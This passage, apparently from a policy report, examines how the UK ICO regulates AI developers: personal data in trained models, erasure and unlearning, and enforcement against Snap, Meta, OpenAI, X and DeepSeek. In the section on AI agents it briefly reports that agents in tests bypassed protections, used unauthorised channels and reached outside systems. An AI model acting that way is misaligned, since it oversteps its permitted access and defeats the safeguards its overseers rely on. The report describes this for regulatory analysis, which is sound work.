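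The ICO has said since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. In December 2024 it rejected the argument that models do not store such data. It said that generative models may embed training data in a form that allows its retrieval, and called for more research into when this happens. It was especially concerned about models that anyone can download. Stan reports that the ICO's October report includes a position on the question, without saying what it is. By then the ICO had accepted that removing people's details from trained models was an unsolved problem, which implies that models can contain them.

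Judges have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that Stability AI's image generator was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. A week later a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, holding that a model that had memorised the lyrics contained copies of them. Neither ruling settles the matter for data protection, where the test is whether information relates to an identifiable person and an exact copy is not needed. A chatbot that tells a user in its own words that Margaret Ellery has multiple sclerosis discloses her personal data, just as it would by quoting the post.

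A model can lawfully contain personal data, just as a customer database can. But if a model is found to contain it, people's data protection rights apply to the model as well as to the dataset it was trained on.

### Objecting and erasure after training

If Margaret learns about the post in 2026, she can write to the developer and object to its use of her data, because it relies on legitimate interests. The developer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If it has none, she can have the data erased. The ICO has said that a developer with a generic or trivial purpose is less likely to override an objection.

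The developer might reply that it cannot tell which data is Margaret's. The ICO accepts that this may sometimes be true, but the developer has to demonstrate it and let her supply more information, such as the address of the forum page. The developer can then easily delete the post from its stored training data, but this doesn't change the model already trained on it. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the post, which the ICO described in 2024 as extremely costly and time-consuming. No developer will do that for one person, and the practical alternatives are all partial remedies.

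*Filtering the training data* protects her in future models. The filter has to recognise her in every copy of the post, including those that call her "Maggie" or "our treasurer", so the developer may need to keep her name on a list of people to exclude. Removing her details can also affect other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text containing personal details such as email addresses, and varied which details they included. Adding some people's details increased the memorisation of other people's by up to 7.5 times. Removing some details led the models to memorise others they had not memorised before. A developer that honours Margaret's request should therefore test the next model again to check whether it has memorised other people's details.

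*Blocking outputs* takes effect immediately but doesn't change the model itself. A filter that looks for Margaret Ellery's name may also block outputs about other people who share it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including David Mayer, which many people share. Blocking also depends on how well the developer's safeguards work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, without any attempt by the researchers to bypass their safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%, even when the researchers tried to bypass its safeguards. Newer models may do better, but once people have downloaded a model, the developer no longer controls the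 filter on their copies.

*Machine unlearning* means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It comes closest to what Margaret is asking for, but it is hard to know whether it has worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities kept on average 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models, as companies routinely do to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the unlearning had hidden much of the information without removing it.

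The regulators respond to these limits differently. The ICO does not count filtering as deletion but, as Heaton notes, has left open how a person can have their data removed from a trained model. The EDPB also concedes that developers cannot easily delete data from a model, but says that if special category data appears in an output, they must block it immediately and should consider unlearning or something equivalent in the longer term. It would accept unlearning as an alternative to filters or retraining once an algorithm can guarantee deletion. It also suggests that developers let people opt out before a scrape begins, without having to give a reason.

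Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for being candid about what developers can know and delete, but complains that its requirements do not always reflect those limits. The criticism is fair on erasure, because a developer that follows every step may still hold the data. However, the steps give Margaret most of what she wants. The chatbot should stop mentioning her illness within days, and the next model should not be trained on it. Developers replace their models often, and once the old model is retired, deleting the post from the training data comes close to real erasure. For this duty, "best available result" is a reasonable description, provided the developer deletes the post from its datasets rather than only blocking her name.

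### What would settle the question

Parliament could resolve the conflict over special category data most directly, without a new AI Act. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, ministers can add conditions under which such data may be used, through regulations that both Houses approve. A new condition would have to fit one of the broad grounds in the UK GDPR, most likely substantial public interest, so ministers would have to explain how training commercial models serves such an interest.

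The European Commission proposed a model for such a rule in November 2025. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting special category data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. If the developer had taken these steps, its use of Margaret's post would be lawful even if the post remained in the model. She would gain a clear right to keep her illness out of the chatbot's answers, but could no longer argue that the developer should never have had the information. The ICO cannot make this change through its statutory code, because a code explains the law and cannot add a condition to it.

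A court could decide whether the *GC* reasoning covers AI training, and whether a model that can reproduce a person's data contains that data. If a senior court held that the search engine cases do not apply, every model trained on a large scrape of the web would immediately be in breach of the law, and ministers would come under heavy pressure to legislate. But a court can rule only if someone brings a case. Supervision doesn't produce one, and few people in Margaret's position could afford to bring it.

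Better technical methods would help most with erasure. If developers could prove, for pounds instead of millions, that they had removed a particular post's influence from a model, they would have no excuse for refusing a valid request, and the ICO could order the deletion knowing that it was possible. Better filters would also reduce the amount of health data that gets into training. Neither would fully solve the problem with special category data, because the developer uses Margaret's diagnosis as soon as it copies the page. Even perfect unlearning happens after that, and the developer would still need a condition for the copying itself, which the law does not yet provide.

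## Do promises or formal orders change what developers do?

Much of the dispute over the ICO's programme is about whether persuasion or orders will make developers meet legal duties they can already meet, such as explaining what data they train on. Since 2023, regulators in the UK, Italy and Ireland have tried persuasion, orders, court action and fines over AI products, and researchers have graded companies on promises they made to the US government. These cases allow a rough comparison of what each approach changed, how quickly, and whether the change lasted.

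### Snap's My AI

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for its paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. Snap built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology and did not train the underlying model. This makes Snap a deployer, so the case is better evidence about the ICO's methods than about training data. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), children aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the weeks when only subscribers had it.

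The ICO first approached Snap informally. It met the company the day after the full launch, asked it to answer some published questions about generative AI, and on 17 May asked to see its impact assessment. Snap replied that the assessment was a "live document" and that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". The ICO sent a formal information notice on 19 May. Snap supplied the latest version of the assessment within a week and complete copies of all four versions by 5 June.

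All four versions of Snap's assessment recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which Snap had "accepted". On the face of it, that obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch, but it had not. The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June. On 6 October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, proposing to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had an assessment that the ICO accepted. Snapchat had 21 million monthly UK users that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

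Snap sent a fifth assessment 47 days later. It described the processing in much more detail, considered how a chatbot might lead people to share more sensitive information, and examined the risks to teenagers separately. On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that this version met the legal requirements, so there were no grounds for the order. The ICO also accepted, based on a signed witness statement, that Snap had entered the "high" rating by mistake and repeated it in all four versions without anyone noticing.

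Snap also revised its privacy policy and the notice people see when they first use the chatbot. My AI stayed available throughout. The ICO examined only Snap's impact assessment and duty to consult, and did not decide whether Snap's wider use of data for the chatbot was lawful.

In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO used the case to tell the industry to assess risks before launching products. Other companies could draw a less helpful conclusion, because Snap launched with an assessment that the ICO provisionally found inadequate, produced an adequate one almost nine months later, and paid no penalty. The ICO never issued a final order, but Snap acted only after the ICO had used a legal power or threatened to use one, so both sides of the argument can cite the case.

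### Pauses in training on users' posts

In June 2024 Meta was about to start training AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the UK and the EU. The ICO asked it to pause its UK plans, and it did. In September, after a pause of about three months, Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK, having made it simpler for people to object and given them longer to do so. The ICO said that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

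The EU pause began in the same month, also through talks, and lasted almost a year. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, secured the pause and then asked the EDPB for what became Opinion 28/2024. By the time Meta started training in May 2025, it had improved its notices and objection process. It had also added technical safeguards to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's outputs.

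Meta made more changes before starting in the EU than the ICO reported when Meta resumed in the UK. Both regulators used persuasion rather than orders, so that choice cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is the longer delay in the EU, since each month without European data gave Meta more reason to offer safeguards. Another is that the Irish regulator had the support of the other EU authorities. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because Meta may have extended the later EU safeguards to UK users.

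LinkedIn had already begun training when the ICO intervened. In September 2024 users noticed a setting that by default allowed the company to train generative AI on their data. The ICO raised concerns, and within days LinkedIn suspended training on UK users' data while it discussed the matter with the regulator. The ICO included LinkedIn and Meta in the results it announced in January 2026. A pause delays training and may improve the conditions for it, but it does not change any model the company has already trained.

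Both companies paused their use of people's data, and LinkedIn did so faster than any formal order could have gone through an appeal. But neither pause was meant to be permanent, and the ICO did not publish how many people then objected or whether the companies honoured their objections.

### Two ICO programmes that counted results

The ICO has better figures for companies outside AI. In 2024 and 2025 it audited 28 companies that supply educational technology to schools, such as software for tracking behaviour, safeguarding and lessons. It published the results on 24 June 2026, and *ICO spotlight on Edtech* (Leiu, 2026) summarises them. Around 80% of the companies did not explain their use of children's data in enough detail, and more than 40% had no impact assessment. Several were using pupils' data to train AI features, and some had suppliers whose terms let the suppliers keep children's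 data for AI training.

The ICO made 596 recommendations, about 21 for each company, and the companies accepted 98% of them. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, though, and Leiu gives no figure for how many the companies have carried out. The ICO has since asked the 12 companies where it considered the risks highest for evidence that they have fixed the problems. If it publishes that evidence, it will have a count of faults at the start and of repairs at the end, which the AI programme lacks.

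The ICO's cookie campaign comes closer to that standard, because the regulator checked the websites and found that nearly all of them passed. The few that failed received preliminary enforcement notices, so website owners were being persuaded under the threat of an order. They could also fix a cookie banner in an afternoon. The campaign shows that the ICO can change a whole industry's behaviour without many fines when the fault is visible and easy to correct, but outsiders cannot see an AI developer's filters, and the filters are not easy to improve.

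### Promises to the White House

Companies have also made promises that no regulator oversees. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded the signatories on what they had disclosed, and their average score was 53%.

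To get this figure, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 items and gave each company one point or none for each item. They counted only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

Nine of the ten developers in the ICO's programme had signed, all except DeepSeek. Their average was 60%, with a wide spread.

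| Developer | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

Companies scored well where keeping the promise also served their business. All 16 described what their models can do, which helps to sell them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

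A company could score low without breaking its promise, because the companies had promised to publish only some of this information and have good reasons to keep security methods private. Apple had also had only five months. The researchers looked for steps taken since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did before signing. They also had no scores from an earlier year for comparison, so even high scores don't prove that the promises changed anything. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better.

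*MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress after one year, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the article as finding more evidence of testing and labelling than of sharing information or reporting to the public. There appears to be no comparable grading for the period after 2024.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them, and let the public check the results. They suggest, for example, that each company publish a report after six months on what it has done. The ICO's ten developers would therefore report in April 2027. The ICO has an advantage that the White House lacked, because data protection law applies to the developers whether or not they keep their commitments.

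Governments and charities have continued to collect pledges. In September 2026 the Trump administration and leading developers agreed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". LaCasse reports that companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December. Internal controls and independent compliance committees are to follow by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make the pledges easier to track than those of 2023, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one.

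The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are much less specific. After two months of talks, the signatories promised to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. According to LaCasse, it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are too new to judge their effect, and their general wording will make that difficult later, because a company could describe almost any product as honest by design.

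### Italy's block and fine on OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy after a formal order from the country's data protection regulator, the Garante. On 20 March, a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set conditions for the service's return, covering transparency, people's rights and the lawful basis for training on users' data, and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet them. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, 29 days after the block. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) records that OpenAI had by then published an information page for users and non-users. It had also introduced a training opt-out and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. OpenAI made a training opt-out available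 outside Italy too, so the Italian order helped to change the product in Britain.

The page for non-users resembles the change that Anthropic made under the ICO's programme. The Garante obtained this kind of explanation from OpenAI in a month, but it was dealing with only one company and one service, and getting it that quickly involved cutting off all ChatGPT users in Italy.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, more than two weeks after its service returned. The Garante later accused OpenAI of never running the campaign. No court has ruled on that accusation, but if it is correct, OpenAI met the conditions for returning to the Italian market and neglected one that was due afterwards. The formal order would then have been as easy to neglect as a promise once the service was back.

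On 2 November 2024, 19 months after the block, the Garante decided to fine OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported a €15 million penalty for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis. The Garante also ordered a six-month publicity campaign. OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 the court suspended both measures, requiring a guarantee for the full fine.

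On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, but the court held that an unfinished case must pass to the new lead authority.

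The judgment therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Other national authorities had already sent it their files, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante does not appear to have announced an appeal. Three years after the block, the only concrete result was the changes OpenAI made to restore its service.

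This defeat is weak evidence of how a British fine would fare, because the UK left the one-stop shop with Brexit and OpenAI could not use the same defence against the ICO. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over advertising for a different reason. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the fine.

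The Garante has continued to fine AI companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists poor information for users, a late impact assessment and weak protection for children among the failings. The company had to appoint a representative in the EU, which is required only of companies without a base there, so the problem that undid the OpenAI fine should not arise.

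### Ireland's court action against X

In the summer of 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with two companies that wanted to train AI on social media posts. Meta agreed to pause before it started. X (formerly Twitter) had already switched on data sharing for EU users to train the Grok chatbot, and added an opt-out only later. The regulator used its power under section 134 of the Irish data protection act to seek an urgent court order against X. Kelly and O'Shea point out that it secured Meta's pause without invoking that power.

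The regulator applied to the Irish High Court in August, and X agreed to suspend the processing. The case ended in September, about a month after the application, when X made the undertaking permanent. Pinsent Masons reports that X also deleted the data it had already used for this purpose. An undertaking to a court is much stronger than a commitment to the ICO because the court can punish a company that breaks it.

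The Data Protection Commission's 2024 announcement described the undertaking as covering EU users' public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August of that year, a narrower scope than some summaries suggest. The undertaking did not settle whether X could lawfully train Grok on such posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened a full inquiry into that question (Data Protection Commission, 2025). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the inquiry among the year's new cases, and the regulator does not appear to have announced a decision since.

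In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry into X, this time over sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok, some involving children. The UK's own Grok investigation deals with similar images. The 2024 court action quickly achieved what the regulator wanted, but it could not have prevented the images because it concerned only training data, not what the chatbot produces.

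### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 (Chiara, 2025). The companies that run it had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. In March 2026, the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the ban was still in place and that DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market.

This order has lasted longer than the one against OpenAI because DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, did not negotiate. OpenAI's service was back within a month. The ban on DeepSeek protects people in Italy who would otherwise have typed personal details into the service, but it does not appear to have improved how the company handles data. Blocking the service also does not stop people from using DeepSeek's models, which the company publishes for anyone to download and run.

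The ICO, by contrast, wrote to DeepSeek at about the same time and eventually obtained a change or a promise. Its account doesn't include what DeepSeek changed or promised, so we can't be confident that persuasion achieved more with this company than a ban, though it appears to have. If it was only a paragraph in a privacy policy, Italy's ban may still protect Italians better than the ICO's approach protects Britons.

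### Comparing the cases

| Case | Tool | Time taken | Result | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap, UK | Information notices, then a threatened order | 47 days from the threat | New impact assessment and clearer notices | Closed in May 2024 |
| Meta, UK | Request | Pause of about three months | Simpler objection, longer to object | Training resumed |
| Meta, EU | Talks | Pause of almost a year | Better notices and objections, two technical safeguards | Training began in May 2025 |
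| LinkedIn, UK | Concerns raised | Days | Training suspended | Named in the ICO's January 2026 results |
| OpenAI, Italy | Block | 29 days | Information page, opt-out, age check | Service restored in April 2023 |
| OpenAI, Italy | Fine | 19 months after the block | No further change known | Annulled in March 2026 |
| X, Ireland | Court application | About a month | Stopped using certain posts | Undertaking permanent; inquiry into training opened in 2025 |
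| DeepSeek, Italy | Block | Immediate | Service excluded | Still in force in March 2026 |

Companies changed fastest when they could not use data, or risked losing that ability, until they had satisfied a regulator. This happened with ChatGPT in Italy and with X, where regulators used formal powers, and with LinkedIn, which stopped using the data after the ICO raised concerns. The Italian fine took far longer and had no lasting effect. It therefore makes little sense to treat formal action as a single remedy, because delay hurts a company that has been ordered to stop but works against the regulator when a company appeals a fine.

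There are too few cases to conclude much more, and regulators choose their tools to fit the company, which distorts any comparison. The Irish regulator went to court against X because X was already using the data, and talked to Meta because Meta was willing to wait. We cannot tell from the outcomes what would have happened if it had negotiated with X and taken Meta to court. X might have stopped after another month of talks, or a court order might have won more from Meta.

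Many of the changes developers made under supervision were also made under threat of an order. Snap rewrote its assessment while facing a draft order, and Meta could see within weeks what the Irish regulator was prepared to do to X. Responsive regulation is meant to combine persuasion with the threat of enforcement, so these cases do not show what persuasion achieves alone. The White House commitments come closest to showing that, and the average company could show that it had done about half of what it promised. If the ICO's threats become less believable, as its critics fear after years of few fines, its future results could be closer to those of the White House commitments.

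Regulators also affect one another's results. By the time the ICO's programme began in 2025, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT for the Garante, and Meta had spent months negotiating with the Irish regulator. Some of what the ICO counts as a success of supervision may therefore result from formal action elsewhere. The ICO would have found it harder to rely on persuasion alone if no other regulator had issued orders.

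Almost everything in these cases concerns documents, settings and permission to use data. None of the regulators reported testing whether a model revealed less personal information after they acted, the result that matters most to someone whose details are already in the training data. The ICO could get better evidence fairly cheaply by choosing five of the ten developers at random for a closer technical audit and comparing how much personal data testers can extract from each group's models before the audit and a year later. Ten companies is a small sample, but if the audited developers' models leaked much less than the others, the ICO would know that closer scrutiny was worth the money.

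## Where the ICO goes beyond supervision: Grok and AI agents

Of the eleven developers the ICO chose to supervise, it has formally investigated only xAI over its AI products since the programme began. It has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and use tools with little human supervision. How the ICO handled these two matters gives some idea of what makes it go further than asking a developer to improve, and whether the rest of the industry has reason to fear the same treatment.

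### The Grok investigations

In early January 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. On 7 January the ICO said it had urgently asked the companies behind Grok for information. Ofcom, which regulates online safety, opened an investigation on 12 January, and on 3 February the ICO (2026) opened its own formal investigations.

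The ICO is investigating X.AI LLC, which built the image generator, and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), which offered it to users of the social network X. According to Reuters, XIUC is based in Dublin and is X's data controller in the EU. Because the ICO is investigating both companies, they will find it harder to blame each other.

The ICO wants to know whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built suitable safeguards into Grok. A photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data, and so is a fake nude based on it. A company that relied on legitimate interests to process the photograph would have to argue that its interests outweighed hers, which would be very difficult. Whether the safeguards were suitable depends more on engineering evidence, such as what xAI tested before release and which requests Grok refused. The ICO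 says it will examine legal bases and design choices in Grok's development as well as its deployment. That scope is broad enough to include training data, the main subject of the supervision programme.

Two days after opening the case, the ICO gained powers to compel interviews and require technical reports. William Malcolm, its executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, had just told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO would "not hesitate" to use them where the public needed protection, according to an uncorrected transcript. Grok would be an obvious case for a technical report, but the ICO has not said whether it has required one.

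Ofcom's case is narrower because it concerns the social network, not every use of Grok. Andrew Breeze, an Ofcom director, told the same committee that the online safety rules do not clearly cover some uses of chatbots and image generators. The ICO can act wherever a company processes personal data under UK law.

| | ICO | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 3 February 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Companies | XIUC and X.AI LLC | XIUC |
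| Law | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| Main question | Did the companies use people's data lawfully and build in safeguards? | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content reaching its users? |
| Maximum fine | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Latest known position | Under way on 8 October | Narrowed on 14 October; update due by the end of the year |

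Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment providers or advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains why it narrowed the case in October. Ofcom had identified a fault that, in certain circumstances, let accounts without a verified age reach pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. The company corrected it as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom made no finding, so this part of the formal investigation ended much as supervision does.

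SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) notes that creating or requesting such images also became unlawful on 6 February under the 2025 Act. That law applies to the people who ask for the images, while the two regulators are dealing with the companies.

As of early December, neither regulator appears to have announced a provisional finding. In the Snap case, the ICO issued its preliminary enforcement notice 105 days after opening the investigation, but the Grok investigations have lasted ten months. They are more complicated, with two companies and several other regulators involved. But the ICO paused its supervision of xAI when it began investigating, so the delay has so far left people whose data xAI used for training with neither a commitment nor a ruling.

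### Why xAI and not the other ten

The ICO has not publicly explained why it investigated xAI while continuing to supervise the other developers, so any explanation is an inference from its statements and the timing.

The visibility of the harm is the explanation that best fits the ICO's decision to investigate Grok. When it opened the case, the ICO cited "immediate and significant harm", particularly to children, and its draft enforcement guidance lists the degree of harm among the reasons to open an investigation. Anyone could see the images on X, and victims could recognise themselves, whereas a person whose old forum post is in a training dataset usually cannot tell that it is there. If the ICO responds mainly to harm that people can see, a developer could do widespread but hidden damage without being investigated, unless the ICO tested models itself.

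There is little evidence that xAI refused to cooperate. The ICO opened its formal investigations 27 days after its January statement, which left enough time for xAI to give an unsatisfactory answer but not for prolonged obstruction. In the Snap case, too, the ICO seems to have investigated more because of the content of the company's impact assessments than because of its reluctance to share them.

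Public pressure is harder to separate from harm, because the images caused both. Ofcom had opened its case three weeks earlier, so inaction by the ICO would have been conspicuous. ARY News' *UK privacy watchdog launches investigation into Grok* describes governments and regulators around the world cracking down on sexually explicit content. But the ICO does not always give way to pressure. It stood by its decision not to investigate the Ministry of Defence's Afghan data leak, even after Open Rights Group and its allies wrote that Parliament had given it powers "not to politely hope for the best". That decision also shows that the ICO does not investigate every case of grave harm, although the ministry was a public body that had given it assurances.

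Most likely, visible harm led to the investigations and public pressure sped them up. If so, the other ten developers have good reason to think that a public scandal with identifiable victims could bring a formal investigation within a month, but much less reason to fear one over an inadequate privacy notice. Malcolm told the committee that the ICO has "sufficient powers", so it cannot blame the law if it rarely uses them. Developers would also take the threat less seriously if the Grok investigation went on for years without a decision.

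### The enquiries about AI agents

If a company asks an agent to book a business trip for an employee, the agent might read her calendar, find her passport number in an old email and give it to an airline's website. Nobody at the company chose those steps individually, and some may go beyond what anyone intended.

In October the ICO disclosed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. Stan writes that in some reported cases agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The press accounts do not say whether the agents obtained anyone's personal data, which the ICO would need to establish before it could find a breach of data protection law.

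Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, points out that these enquiries are continuing and that the ICO has imposed no penalty and found nobody in breach. The ICO does not appear to have opened an investigation since. The difference from Grok supports the view that visible harm matters more than publicity, because the agent incidents also made the news but had no comparable group of identifiable victims. The agent enquiries may also be at an earlier stage.

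Nevinson said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had taken the same position in its January Tech Futures report on agents. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* states that agents are not legal entities and should not become legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

Another chapter, the ICO's *Innovation opportunities*, says that agentic systems "must never take actions that break the law". This is a reasonable goal for companies, but it doesn't mean that a company has broken the law whenever its agent misbehaves. The UK GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and an agent might defeat measures that were appropriate when the company chose them. When the ICO sets a fine, it must also consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent. A developer could therefore argue that it could not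 have foreseen what its agent did, although each published incident weakens that argument.

### The January report on agents

The ICO was the first data protection regulator to publish a report on agents, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The report described four ways that agents' abilities and organisations' use of agents might develop over two to five years.

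Lewis Silkin (2026) contrasts two of these scenarios. In one, agents work poorly and might send a customer's records to the wrong person. In the other, they work as designed but still raise serious privacy concerns. A personal assistant that never makes a mistake may still need access to its owner's bank account, medical appointments and inbox, including everything friends and colleagues have written to her. Better engineering would reduce the errors but might make the privacy problem worse, because people would trust the assistant with more.

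In January the ICO mostly offered help. It invited developers to use its free advice service and regulatory sandbox, and promised workshops with industry in *Next steps*. It also suggested that agents could improve compliance, for example by monitoring other agents or checking their permissions. By October it was questioning named companies about specific incidents, while still asking the wider industry for evidence before writing any rules.

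### What the ICO asked the industry

The call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November. In a 37-page document, the ICO explained how it interprets the current law under six themes and asked organisations how they cope with it. The document is not binding, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, but it indicates where the ICO may set limits later. Rijo (2026) counted the requests for evidence in a second article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*.

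| Theme | Requests | An example of what the ICO wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Logs that record which agent took each action and reveal any tampering |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries after a task, showing what the agent did and with whose data |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers so that each knows who is controller and who is processor |
| Automated decision-making | 5 | How logs help when a decision has several stages |
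| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real examples of how organisations decide whether a new use of data fits the original purpose |
| Lawful processing | 4 | Legitimate interests assessments for training "orchestrator" models, which coordinate other agents |

Several of these requests concern records, because an agent may contact a dozen services to complete one task. If a medical letter ends up in the wrong place, the company needs a log to find out which step sent it there, and the ICO needs to know that nobody has altered the log. But a complete log of what an agent read and sent contains a second copy of the personal data, which the company then has to protect and eventually delete.

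The ICO also asked whether uncertainty about data protection law had delayed or stopped any deployments. It conceded that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges" and that organisations will need technical solutions too. It does not appear to have published any of the responses by early December.

A week before the call closed, the ICO applied the same position to online advertising. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) concludes that agents create no new data protection requirements, and that an organisation remains responsible when an agent runs its campaign. It tells organisations to obtain evidence about their suppliers' data sources and controls rather than rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The ICO could usefully apply this advice to its own supervision programme, which seems to have relied mainly on documents.

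### The statutory code and its timetable

Responses to the call for evidence will also inform the statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Section 124A, which the 2025 Act added to the Data Protection Act 2018, lets ministers require the ICO to write such a code. They did so through regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026, three weeks after being laid before Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*.

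The code must cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and must include guidance on children's data. It will not cover the intelligence services. The regulations do not define "AI". Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) quotes the minister, Ian Murray, as saying this leaves the ICO free to decide which issues to address. The ICO can therefore include agents without waiting for ministers to amend the regulations.

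The expected date for the ICO's AI code of practice has slipped. Early in the year, Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* anticipated a code in 2026. In April, Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* described the duty to write one. By August, Arnold & Porter did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Related guidance on automated decisions may be late too. Arnold & Porter expected the final version in the summer, but in mid-November the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

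The ICO still has to consult on the code, obtain an independent panel's views and submit it to ministers, who lay it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, the ICO issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later. Even a code that reached Parliament at the start of January 2027 could not apply before March, and the ICO does not appear to have published a draft yet.

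### Whether the code would make the promises enforceable

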